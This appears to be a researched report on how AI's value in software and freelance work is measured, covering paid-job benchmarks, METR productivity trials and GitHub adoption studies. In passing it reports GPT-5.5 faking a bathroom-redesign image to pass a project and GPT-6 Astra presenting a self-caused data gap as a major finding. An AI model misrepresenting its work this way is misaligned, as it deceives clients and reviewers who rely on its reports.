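The dental software firm could also pay a freelancer to build the invoice feature. They would agree on a description and a price, and the firm would pay if the result was good enough. Freelancing sites such as Upwork arrange many jobs like this. Researchers can give an AI system the same description and judge whether its work would have earned the fee.

A benchmark can then weight each job by its price. If job $i$ paid $p_i$, and $s_i$ is 1 when the AI's work is acceptable and 0 when it isn't, the share of fees earned is

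$$\frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Fixing a typo counts as much as building an app in an ordinary pass rate. A job's price is a rough guide to how much work it takes, but a worse guide to what the result is worth, because clients usually hope to gain more than they pay.

OpenAI applied this idea to software in early 2025 with SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of over 1,400 Upwork software jobs that had paid $1 million in total, or roughly $700 each. The leading models of the time could not solve most of them, according to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025), but those models are now long out of date. That paper introduces a similar benchmark of more than 1,100 tasks, priced at an average of about $306. These prices are estimates, which are weaker evidence than fees because no client had to agree to them.

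### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, covers much larger jobs. Its 240 projects include product animations, floor plans, web games and interactive charts. The team bought most of them from freelancers as samples of past work. The projects took the freelancers an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5), and the average price was about $600 (median $200).

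An agent gets the brief and the input files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does and whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

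The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree almost as often, about 94% of the time, because they would both reject nearly everything.

Scores were close to zero at first but had risen quickly by July 2026.

| System | Date of result | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% |
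| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |

Some of the rise comes from better test conditions. Agents originally had one hour per project and little useful software, according to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). By July they had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A second agent criticised each piece of work, and the first agent revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out.

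But extra time and software did not help much on their own, since Claude Opus 4.5 had both and still scored only about 4%. Better models probably account for much of the later rise. Claude Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two models tested in July, though mainly because it costs more to use.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human judges with an AI judge. It tuned this judge to match human verdicts on older models' work, then used it on two newer models. The AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while the human judges accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. A judge had to open the 3D model, which was crude and had no textures, to notice. The AI judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could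 help to track progress, but it greatly overstated how much work clients would accept.

The index is only indirect evidence about software. Mazeika and colleagues excluded back-end development, the code that runs where users can't see it, because people can't easily evaluate it in a web browser. This would rule out much of the invoice feature. The software that remains is mostly visual. Some of the agents' web games worked but had poor graphics, which says little about their programming. Even in 2025, agents did well at writing code for interactive charts.

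In the July results, the agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the human working time for a project increased, so a time horizon would make little sense here. The Center for AI Safety thinks that longer coding tasks are harder for AI, but that other factors affect difficulty more across such varied work. For example, an agent can fail to transcribe music that a professional could transcribe quickly.

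### Share of jobs and share of fees

An agent that completes 2% of the jobs may earn more or less than 2% of the money. The 240 projects were worth $143,991 in total, and the 2025 results show how far the two shares can differ.

| Model | Jobs completed | Share of jobs | Fees earned | Share of fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
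| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |

Grok 4 completed one more job than GPT-5 but earned $322 less. For all three models, the share of fees earned was smaller than the share of jobs completed, because they completed lower-paying jobs. The jobs Grok 4 completed paid an average of $172 and those GPT-5 completed paid an average of $295, compared with $600 across all jobs.

The difference between the share of jobs an agent completes and the share of fees it earns could stay large as agents improve. Half of the projects, 120 in all, paid $200 or less. An agent that completed only those would have earned at most $24,000, or 17% of the fees.

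Weighting by price also makes scores less stable when few jobs succeed. The most expensive project paid over $10,000, about 7% of all the fees and as much as 50 projects at the median price. In 2025, an agent that completed only that project would have earned several times as much as the best system earned from all its jobs.

Fees also don't account for the cost of running the AI. If Claude Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every project, including the ones it failed, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the average fee. The actual cost was lower because most attempts finished within the budget, and a client could reduce it further by avoiding projects that agents usually fail. Mazeika and colleagues also estimate how much AI would reduce the cost of all 240 projects, but their formula leaves out failed attempts and the time people spend checking the work.

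### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has shorter tasks from a much wider range of jobs. Experienced professionals wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each of 44 occupations. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average, and half take four hours or less. Their average value is $391 and the median is $147, but no client paid these amounts. Patwardhan and colleagues multiplied the hours for each task by the median wage in that occupation, so the values add little to the information in the hours.

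Experts from the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's, without being told which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% and GPT-5.2 71%, according to Brand and Burnham.

Software developers are one of the 44 occupations and have 30 tasks, but only five of those are in the set of 220 that the experts graded. Doing one more of these five tasks well would raise a model's score for software alone by 20 percentage points.

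Results varied widely between occupations, so the overall score is not a safe substitute for the score in any one of them. A newer benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields including software engineering, chip design and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) called it "bad at software engineering" in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

Work that loses a comparison can still be useful. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing work, they most often called it "acceptable but subpar", though about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". A client might accept the subpar version if it cost a tenth as much.

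GDPval also provides times for the earlier calculation of the human time an agent saves. The experts reported that the graded tasks took them an average of 404 minutes, and other experts checked those figures. Reviewing a model's work took a recorded average of 109 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the experts if nobody checked its work. If an expert reviewed each attempt and redid the task when the result wasn't good enough, the speed-up fell to 1.12 times.

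A higher success rate helps, but only up to a point. If 74% of attempts were good enough, the same calculation would give a speed-up of about

$$\frac{404}{109 + 0.26 \times 404} \approx 1.9$$

Even if every attempt succeeded, the speed-up would be at most 3.7 times. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that this calculation somewhat understates the speed-up, because experts get quicker at reviewing with practice and human work usually needs review too.

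### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI compared models with the standard it expects of its own employees. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

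Epoch would have rejected the models' work on every task or sent it back for changes, so the 65% figure doesn't mean that the models finished 65% of the tasks. Someone would also have had to find the mistakes. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but limited the length of their output too strictly, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a major finding about the models' abilities. A reader who hadn't checked the set-up could easily have believed it.

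In November, none of the six models that Hong tested met the employee standard either, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

These results probably understate how well AI does well-specified software work. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. They also removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do, the average score will understate progress. The tests also cover only a few tasks at one research organisation, which has little in common with a firm that sells booking software.

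### Finished briefs and absent clients

Whole paid jobs are much closer to ordinary work than small bug fixes are, but in these tests someone has already decided what to ask for. The freelancers who supplied projects for the Remote Labor Index also supplied the briefs, and reviewers checked that the briefs were complete. In GDPval, experts rated 89% of the tasks as well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context.

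An agent also can't ask the client anything. The Remote Labor Index excludes work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, which makes the projects easier to test but can put agents at a disadvantage. A freelancer may have sent a draft, heard that the client hated the colours, and changed them. The agent has to match the final version without that feedback.

Upwork ran a similar test on 322 jobs that freelancers had already completed to their clients' satisfaction. Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 acceptance criteria for each job, according to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*. Using accepted jobs ensures a person could do the work, but it leaves out jobs where the client and the freelancer never agreed on what was wanted.

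Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful as it improves on tests like these. But they think that if AI scored near-perfectly, people would spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking while AI did the isolated tasks. That outcome would be stronger evidence that AI can match a freelancer on a defined job than that it can replace a developer.

Nobody maintains the work produced for the Remote Labor Index, either. Its judges spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each comparison, which is enough time to notice an ugly web page or a missing file but not to find out whether another programmer could add a feature to the code next year. This matters less for freelance work, since many freelancers also hand over the files and move on. It matters more for in-house developers, such as those at the dental software firm, who would have to update the invoice code when the tax rules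 changed.

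## Time saved and value gained in studies of developers

A firm that wouldn't trust an agent with a whole job may still gain a lot by giving agents to its developers. The best way to measure that gain is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which developers can use AI, or which tasks they can use it for.

Early trials found large gains. Peng and colleagues (2023) had developers write a basic web server in JavaScript, and those with an AI assistant took about 56% less time. Cui and colleagues found a 26% rise in completed tasks across 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large firm, according to *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026). Less experienced developers gained the most.

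### METR's first trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, pointed out weaknesses in both designs. The web server was a simple task with visible tests, and the AI models' training data probably included many similar programs. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, and developers can raise that count by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. For METR's trial, Becker and colleagues therefore used real tasks, and developers defined each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI.

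Sixteen developers, who had contributed to their large open-source projects for an average of five years, listed bugs and features to work on. The trial covered 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. Developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a random draw then determined whether they could use AI for it. When they could, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. All the developers reported how long each task took, including any changes after review.

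Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), which is a speed-up factor of 0.84. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI than without it, so the developers overestimated the speed-up by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 / 0.80). Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers a 38% cut.

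The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. But they misjudged how AI affected the time they took. One possible reason is that some of them reported that working with AI felt easier, and people may mistake less effort for less time.

Screen recordings of 74 tasks suggest that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but also had to write prompts, wait for the AI and review its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code.

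Developers' familiarity with the code explains the slowdown better than inexperience with Cursor does, since they slowed down more on the tasks they knew more about. Only 44% had used Cursor before, but those developers slowed down about as much as the others, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

The trial is good evidence that developers can misjudge whether AI saves them time. It is weaker evidence of how much AI slowed them down, because it had only 16 participants and the confidence interval nearly reaches zero. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, and expected that more reliable AI could speed up even developers like these.

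### The follow-up trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025, as more open-source developers were starting to use coding agents. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, and called them unreliable. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Some of the new developers' projects were smaller and less mature than those in the first trial.

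| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Follow-up, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Follow-up, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both intervals in the follow-up include zero, so AI may have saved no time on these tasks. The interval for the new developers also rules out a large saving on the tasks they submitted, so any large saving from AI must have been on their other work.

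METR (2026) found that more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more of them to refuse. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

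Leaving out a few tasks like that can hide a large speed-up. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take five hours with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. All ten take 80 hours by hand and 44 with AI, a 1.8-fold speed-up. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, it shows no speed-up.

METR expects the missing people and tasks to make its estimates too low. The likely direction of the other biases follows from how METR measured time.

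| Problem | Likely effect on the measured speed-up | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who rely heavily on AI declined to take part | Too low | They probably gain more than those who joined |
| Developers held back tasks they wanted to do with AI | Too low | They expected AI to save the most time on these |
| Some developers left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI | Probably too low | The slowest tasks by hand are missing from the average |
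| Developers did other work while agents ran | Probably too low | One hour spent running three agents may go down as an hour on each task |
| The quality of the finished work differed | Either way | Extra tests and documentation take time, and skipping them saves it |

The first trial may have had some of the same bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant described holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. If others did the same, the true slowdown was probably smaller than 19%.

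Still, developers held tasks back because they believed AI would help, and the first trial showed how wrong such beliefs can be. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) provides a partial check, using public data from the follow-up. It estimated that AI cut the time by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. The developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, but TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it gave a larger difference, and reported no margins of error.

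TFD also roughly adjusted for the missing data. AI cut the time by 6% across the tasks in the data. If half of the relevant people and tasks were missing, and these resembled the ones in the data that gained most from AI, the saving would be about 20%, or a speed-up of 1.25 times. TFD chose assumptions that favour AI, but the saving could still exceed 20%, because AI could save more time on the missing tasks than on any in the data.

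METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but considers the trial very weak evidence of how much more. The results are consistent with a modest speed-up on the tasks that developers were willing to do without AI, and don't rule out a much larger one on other tasks.

### Why a speed-up can differ from a value gain

Even a perfect trial of this kind would not show how much more valuable a developer's work had become. When AI makes some tasks quicker, developers do more of them and less other work, so the size of the speed-up depends on which tasks one counts.

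Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, compare the speed-up on old tasks, meaning the work people did before they had AI, with the speed-up on new tasks, meaning the work they choose once they have it. They show that, under certain assumptions, the value gain lies between the two:

$$\text{speed-up on old tasks} \;\le\; \text{value gain} \;\le\; \text{speed-up on new tasks}$$

Suppose a developer at the dental software firm splits a 40-hour week between investigating complaints and building features. Investigating a complaint takes two hours, with or without AI. Building a feature takes four hours by hand and one hour with an agent.

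Each kind of work makes the other more useful, because complaints show which features to build. Suppose the value of a week is $\sqrt{c \times f}$, where $c$ is the number of complaints investigated and $f$ is the number of features built. The developer then does best by spending 20 hours on each kind of work, both before and after getting the agent.

| | Complaints | Features | Hours by hand | Hours with AI |
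|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week chosen without AI | 10 | 5 | 40 | 25 |
| Week chosen with AI | 10 | 20 | 100 | 40 |

The speed-up is 40/25, or 1.6, on the old tasks and 100/40, or 2.5, on the new tasks. The value of the week rises from $\sqrt{50}$ to $\sqrt{200}$, so the value gain is 2.

The order would be the same with other numbers. With AI, the developer could have done 1.6 times as much of the old mix of work, or 16 complaints and eight features. The developer preferred ten complaints and 20 features, so that week must be worth at least 1.6 times as much as the old one.

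The same reasoning in reverse gives the upper limit. Without AI, the developer had time for only 40% of the new week's work, which is four complaints and eight features, but chose to do ten complaints and five features instead. The old week was therefore worth at least 40% as much as the new one, so the new week is worth at most 2.5 times as much as the old one.

In general, let task $j$ take $t_j$ hours by hand and $t'_j$ hours with AI, and let a person do it $x_j$ times before having AI and $x'_j$ times afterwards. The two speed-ups are

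$$\frac{\sum_j t_j x_j}{\sum_j t'_j x_j} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\sum_j t_j x'_j}{\sum_j t'_j x'_j}$$

The two differ only in the amounts of work. The formula discussed earlier, for the gain from speeding up one part of a developer's week, is the first of the two because it keeps the old mix of work. It can therefore understate the gain once developers change what they do.

The value gain is smaller than the speed-up on new tasks because the extra work is worth less. Without AI, the developer stops at five features because a sixth isn't worth four hours. When AI cuts the time per feature to one hour, the developer keeps going until another isn't worth an hour. Counting all 20 features at four hours each treats the twentieth as equal in value to the first few.

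The ordering depends on two main assumptions. The first is that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, which may fail if the firm's customers want only a few more features. The second is that people choose the mix of work that is most valuable to them. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI was saving them time when it wasn't, and people who are that wrong could easily move to a worse mix. Their value gain could then fall below the speed-up on old tasks.

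### Work that people do only because it has become cheap

The speedup from AI can be much larger than the gain in value when AI quickly does tasks that people would never have done by hand. Cunningham and Whitfill call these "Cadillac tasks".

METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week on the website, and AI doesn't affect the other 36 hours, the same week's work would take $36 + 120 = 156$ hours without AI. The speed-up is $156/40 = 3.9$ on new tasks but 1 on old tasks, because the academic's old work takes as long as before.

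The academic chose to build the website in four hours, so it is worth at least four hours of their other work. It is worth less than 120 hours, since they didn't build it by hand. The value gain could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 3.9. If the website is worth six hours of other work, the gain is 42/40, or 1.05, and the academic could accurately report working almost four times as fast while producing 5% more value.

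*Formal Uplift* describes a similar experience that one of its two authors had. Earlier AI tools had not made personal apps worth the effort, but Claude Opus 4.5 could build a working one in a single attempt, so the author started making them. Apps that would once have taken months now took minutes, which felt like a huge gain. But the author had built almost no such apps before, which suggests that they weren't worth much compared with the time they would have taken.

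This argument is weaker for large projects. If a firm didn't build something before AI, that shows only that it was worth less than the time it would have taken, which could still be a lot. For example, a product that would have taken 2,000 hours to build may be worth 1,500 hours of the firm's other work. An agent that let the firm build it in very little time would then add a great deal of value.

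METR's own trials measure something between the two speed-ups, because the developers chose their tasks knowing they might or might not be able to use AI. In the first trial, the developers did not seem to change the kind of work they did, so the effects on time and value were probably similar. In the follow-up, some developers said that agents had changed which tasks they attempted.

### What technical workers report

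Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported a speed-up of 3. For value, METR asked three questions:

- How long would it have taken you to deliver equally valuable work without AI?
- How many copies of you, working without AI, would your team need to replace you?
- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

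The median answers implied value gains between 1.4 and 2.

The speed question was about the tasks people now do, so it is close to a speed-up on new tasks. The ordering implies that this speed-up should exceed the value gain, and it did, though by less than METR had expected. So even if developers are right that they are three times as fast, their manager should not expect three times the value.

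But the answers may be very inaccurate. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and people with unusual experiences of AI may have been more likely to reply. The wording also mattered. METR designed the questions about time and the fraction of value to produce matching answers, but the answers didn't match.

METR also examined seven people who reported value gains of at least ten on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards thinking that they adjusted their answers because they knew about its earlier findings, which would suggest that the other groups' answers were too high.

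The respondents also estimated that their value gain a year earlier, in March 2025, had been 1.3. Developers in METR's first trial believed they had a similar gain at around that time, when AI was in fact slowing them down. If people in 2026 still overrated their gains by a factor of 1.5, the reported value gains of 1.4 to 2 would really be about 0.9 to 1.3, a small gain at best. There is no particular reason, though, to expect the same error with much better tools and different people.

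People seem to value the tools highly. The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the figure relied on an AI model's estimates of people's salaries. Workers may also be willing to pay for an easier job, and their employers receive much of the value of what they produce.

### What METR's transcripts show

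Time saved can be estimated without relying on memory by using transcripts, the records of people's sessions with an agent. METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the work would need to produce the same successful results by hand. The judge ignored failed attempts and time spent setting up the agents.

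METR estimated the time each person spent working with AI by dividing each day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted only once even if the person typed to three agents in it. The resulting speed-ups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times across the seven people.

METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real productivity gain, partly because much of the work may not have been very valuable. One person examined eight pull requests and would not have done about three and a half of them without AI. Those made up about 47% of the estimated time by hand. The AI judge's time estimates were also longer than people's in most of the 34 cases METR checked, and were typically off by a factor of two or three. Several staff members estimated their own speed-up on some of the same days, and all their estimates were lower than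 the judge's.

Counting ten-minute windows may inflate the figures further. If someone reads code an agent wrote for half an hour without typing a message, the count leaves out that half hour, even though it is time spent using the agent.

The transcripts also leave out work that people do without AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes with an agent for four hours, at a speed-up of 4, and spends another four hours in meetings. Counting the meetings reduces the speed-up to 2.5. The dental software firm's complaints and features have the same proportions, and there the value gain was 2 but the speed-up on old tasks was only 1.6. Estimates of the same coding agent's benefit can therefore range from 1.6 to 4, even when people agree on how fast it works.

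The bound is soft because the transcripts cover only Claude Code. Someone who saved even more time by using AI for other work could have an overall gain above these figures, though METR thinks this is unlikely for the seven people it studied.

The person with the speed-up of 13 averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between about 1 and 1.5. In METR's trials, developers worked on one task at a time, so the trials would miss gains from running agents side by side. But if people start with their most valuable tasks, the second and third agents are working on less valuable ones. Seven people are too few to show whether running more agents causes the higher speed-ups, and staff at a research organisation that studies AI may use it unusually well.

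### Trials from the second half of 2026

In METR's newest trial, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone works with AI. Participants in the pilot had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a script that trains an AI model further. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

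This is direct evidence that a better model can make people faster, at least on a well-specified task. Participants could measure the script's running time after every change, so they always knew whether they had made progress. The result does not show how much time either model saves compared with no AI, and it may not hold for less clearly specified work.

Results were much less encouraging at a small firm that programs industrial robots. Fares and Herbold (2026), in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, had four developers do six kinds of task with and without an agent, on two days eight weeks apart. The tasks included finding bugs, reversing a robot's path and stacking batteries, and the team lead expected each to take 30 to 60 minutes.

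The agent made the developers more productive only when they were writing many nearly identical movement routines. They wished the agent could see the simulated robot. They also gave the agent trivial changes that might have been quicker to make by hand. Their results were better on the second day, but Fares and Herbold had changed the agent's set-up by then, so practice may explain only part of the improvement.

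The agent ran on GPT-OSS 120B, a model anyone can download, instead of a leading model, because customers' data had to stay on the firm's own server. The study also covered only four people, too few for a general estimate. Still, it shows that a specialist firm with confidential data may gain far less from agents than one would expect from the best models' scores.

Saving time now can also make later work take longer. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students programmed a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Some had an agent that edited their code. The rest had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

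The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they had a much weaker understanding of their code. All the students then had to add features using only the chatbot. Those who had used the agent did only slightly better, and that was because they started with better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

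A developer who always has an agent may never face that second task. But someone has to review agents' work and decide whether it fits the rest of the program, which is harder for people who don't understand their own code. Professionals might pay closer attention than the students, who earned extra course credit for taking part and had no reason to expect to need the code again.

The largest of the new trials involved social scientists who write code for their research. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), 400 researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents received Claude Code for free. Over the next six months, they began 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers.

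One would expect this if agents mainly speed up the early part of a project, or if the extra projects are ones that researchers would previously have thought not worth starting. However, free access lasted only two months and changed people's habits only modestly. For example, 42% of those with access used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. The effect of actually using an agent could therefore be much larger than the trial suggests. Six months is also a short time to finish an empirical paper, and some of the extra projects may still lead to one.

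## From code written to software released

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers who had started using AI tools, most of them in 2025, to find out how much of the extra code developers write with AI ends up in finished software. They counted each developer's output at every stage from lines of code to releases.

### What changed after developers adopted AI tools

The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete, from 2022, suggests code while a developer types. Supervised agents, from early 2025, edit files and run programs while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, from May 2025, work on a task alone and then submit a pull request. Demirer and colleagues identified who used which tools from public traces on GitHub, such as the instruction file that Claude Code reads when it starts, and from Microsoft's private records of GitHub Copilot users.

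The study pairs each adopter with a developer who never visibly adopted any of the tools, had made a similar number of commits in the previous 11 weeks, and had opened a pull request at the same time of year, one year earlier. Simply comparing each adopter's output before and after adoption would be misleading, because people often pick up a new tool just as they start a busy stretch of work. The comparison group comes from the earlier year because by 2025 many apparent non-adopters were probably using AI without leaving a public trace, which would have hidden some of the effect. The main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial burst of experimenting is over.

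Across all three generations of tools, Demirer and colleagues found that commits rose by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%. These totals add up the effects of each generation. Autocomplete adds 36 percentage points to commits, supervised agents 109 and autonomous agents 34. For releases, autocomplete adds 10 points and supervised agents 20. Autonomous agents have no separate release figure because they can't publish releases, but some of their work is probably included in the 20 points, since many developers in that estimate used both kinds of agent. Even without autonomous agents, the rise in commits would be 145%, far more than the 30% for releases.

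For supervised agents alone, lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%, so the gain shrank at each stage. Agents often write longer code than people do, which inflates the first figure, but this can't explain why releases rose less than pull requests. Developers might also have split the same work into more pieces. The average commit did not get shorter, which is evidence against this, although longer code could hide some of the splitting.

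The 20% increase is an average across groups with quite different results. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code and hardly at all among those who adopted Codex. This gap may be due as much to differences between the people who chose each tool as to the tools themselves.

### Who adopted the tools, and which work counts

Matching on past activity can't remove every difference between people who adopt new tools and people who don't. To see how large the remaining bias might be, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. Adopting GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no clear lasting effect on commits. Adopting Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, was associated with 23% more commits and 12% more releases.

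The Docker effect may not all be bias, since Docker may help people ship software and some who adopted it in 2025 may have started using AI around the same time. But if it were all bias, and the estimates for supervised agents had the same bias, the agents' effect on commits would fall from 109% to 86%, and their effect on releases from 20% to about 8%. The evidence for a rise in coding is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a rise in releases. Autocomplete's estimated effect on releases (10%) is smaller than Docker's (12%), so there is little reason to think autocomplete raised releases at all.

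The averages also give every developer equal weight. If one person goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but the total rises by 11%. Here, the least active developers gained most. Among the 10% of developers whose projects had published releases most often, supervised agents changed the number of releases by −1% (with a standard error of two percentage points). Total releases may therefore have grown by much less than 20%.

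Other features of the data could hide real gains. The release figures cover only developers whose projects had published something in the weeks before adoption, about 12% of those who adopted agents, so they exclude anyone who released their first program with an agent's help. The study also counts how many of a developer's recent projects published at least one release in a given week, regardless of what the release contained. If a project publishes whatever is ready on the first of each month, doubling the number of features would not change the count. The study has no direct measure of quality, so a broken release counts as much as a good one.

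These findings all concern public code. When Demirer and colleagues checked their method against GitHub's internal records for November 2025, they found that it had identified only 24% of the people who used Copilot's autonomous agent. The rest used the agent entirely on private code, as employees of most software firms would. The developers the method identified did 73% of their agent work in public, so the study describes their work fairly well, but it provides little evidence about the dental software firm.

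### How a gain shrinks between stages

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which software passes through six stages: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each stage after the first combines the output of the previous stage with new effort from a person, an AI system or both. For example, to turn the commits for the invoice feature into a pull request, someone has to check that they work together, describe the change and fix whatever clashes with the rest of the program.

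How much the extra code helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is high, a firm can make up for a shortage of reviewers by writing more code. If it is below 1, the scarce input limits output. If it is close to zero, extra code without extra reviewers is about as useless as extra bicycle frames without extra wheels.

Suppose that AI multiplies the output of one stage by $A$, while effort at the next stage stays the same. The output of the next stage is then multiplied by

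$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, and $\rho$ is a convenient way to write it. The weight $\theta$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the next stage depends on material from below. If $\theta$ is 0.5, 1% more material raises output by about 0.5% at the starting point.

Take $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\theta = 0.5$, which makes $\rho$ equal to −3. The supervised agents' 741% rise in lines of code means 8.4 times as much code, so the next stage grows by a factor of

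$$\left[0.5 \times 8.4^{-3} + 0.5\right]^{-1/3} \approx 1.26$$

An 8.4-fold rise in code therefore raises output at the next stage by about 26%. Putting 1.26 into the formula gives 1.10, so output rises by about 10% at the stage after that, and by less than 5% at the following one.

More code would hardly change this. As $A$ grows without limit, $A^{-3}$ falls to zero and the result approaches $0.5^{-1/3}$, which is again about 1.26. Even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by only about 26%, because the effort available to turn code into something useful has not grown.

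This ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity $\sigma$. With $\theta$ still at 0.5, unlimited code would double the output of the next stage if $\sigma$ were 0.5, and multiply it by eight if $\sigma$ were 0.75. If $\sigma$ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. At 0.5 the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, used earlier for speeding up a share of a developer's week, so an elasticity of 0.25 gives a lower ceiling than Amdahl's law does.

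Demirer and colleagues estimated the two parameters from the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing lines of code. The best fit was $\theta \approx 0.75$ and $\sigma \approx 0.25$. The table compares the observed gains with those the formula gives when these values apply at every stage.

| Stage | Autocomplete, observed | Autocomplete, model | Supervised agents, observed | Supervised agents, model |
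|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | starting point | 741% | starting point |
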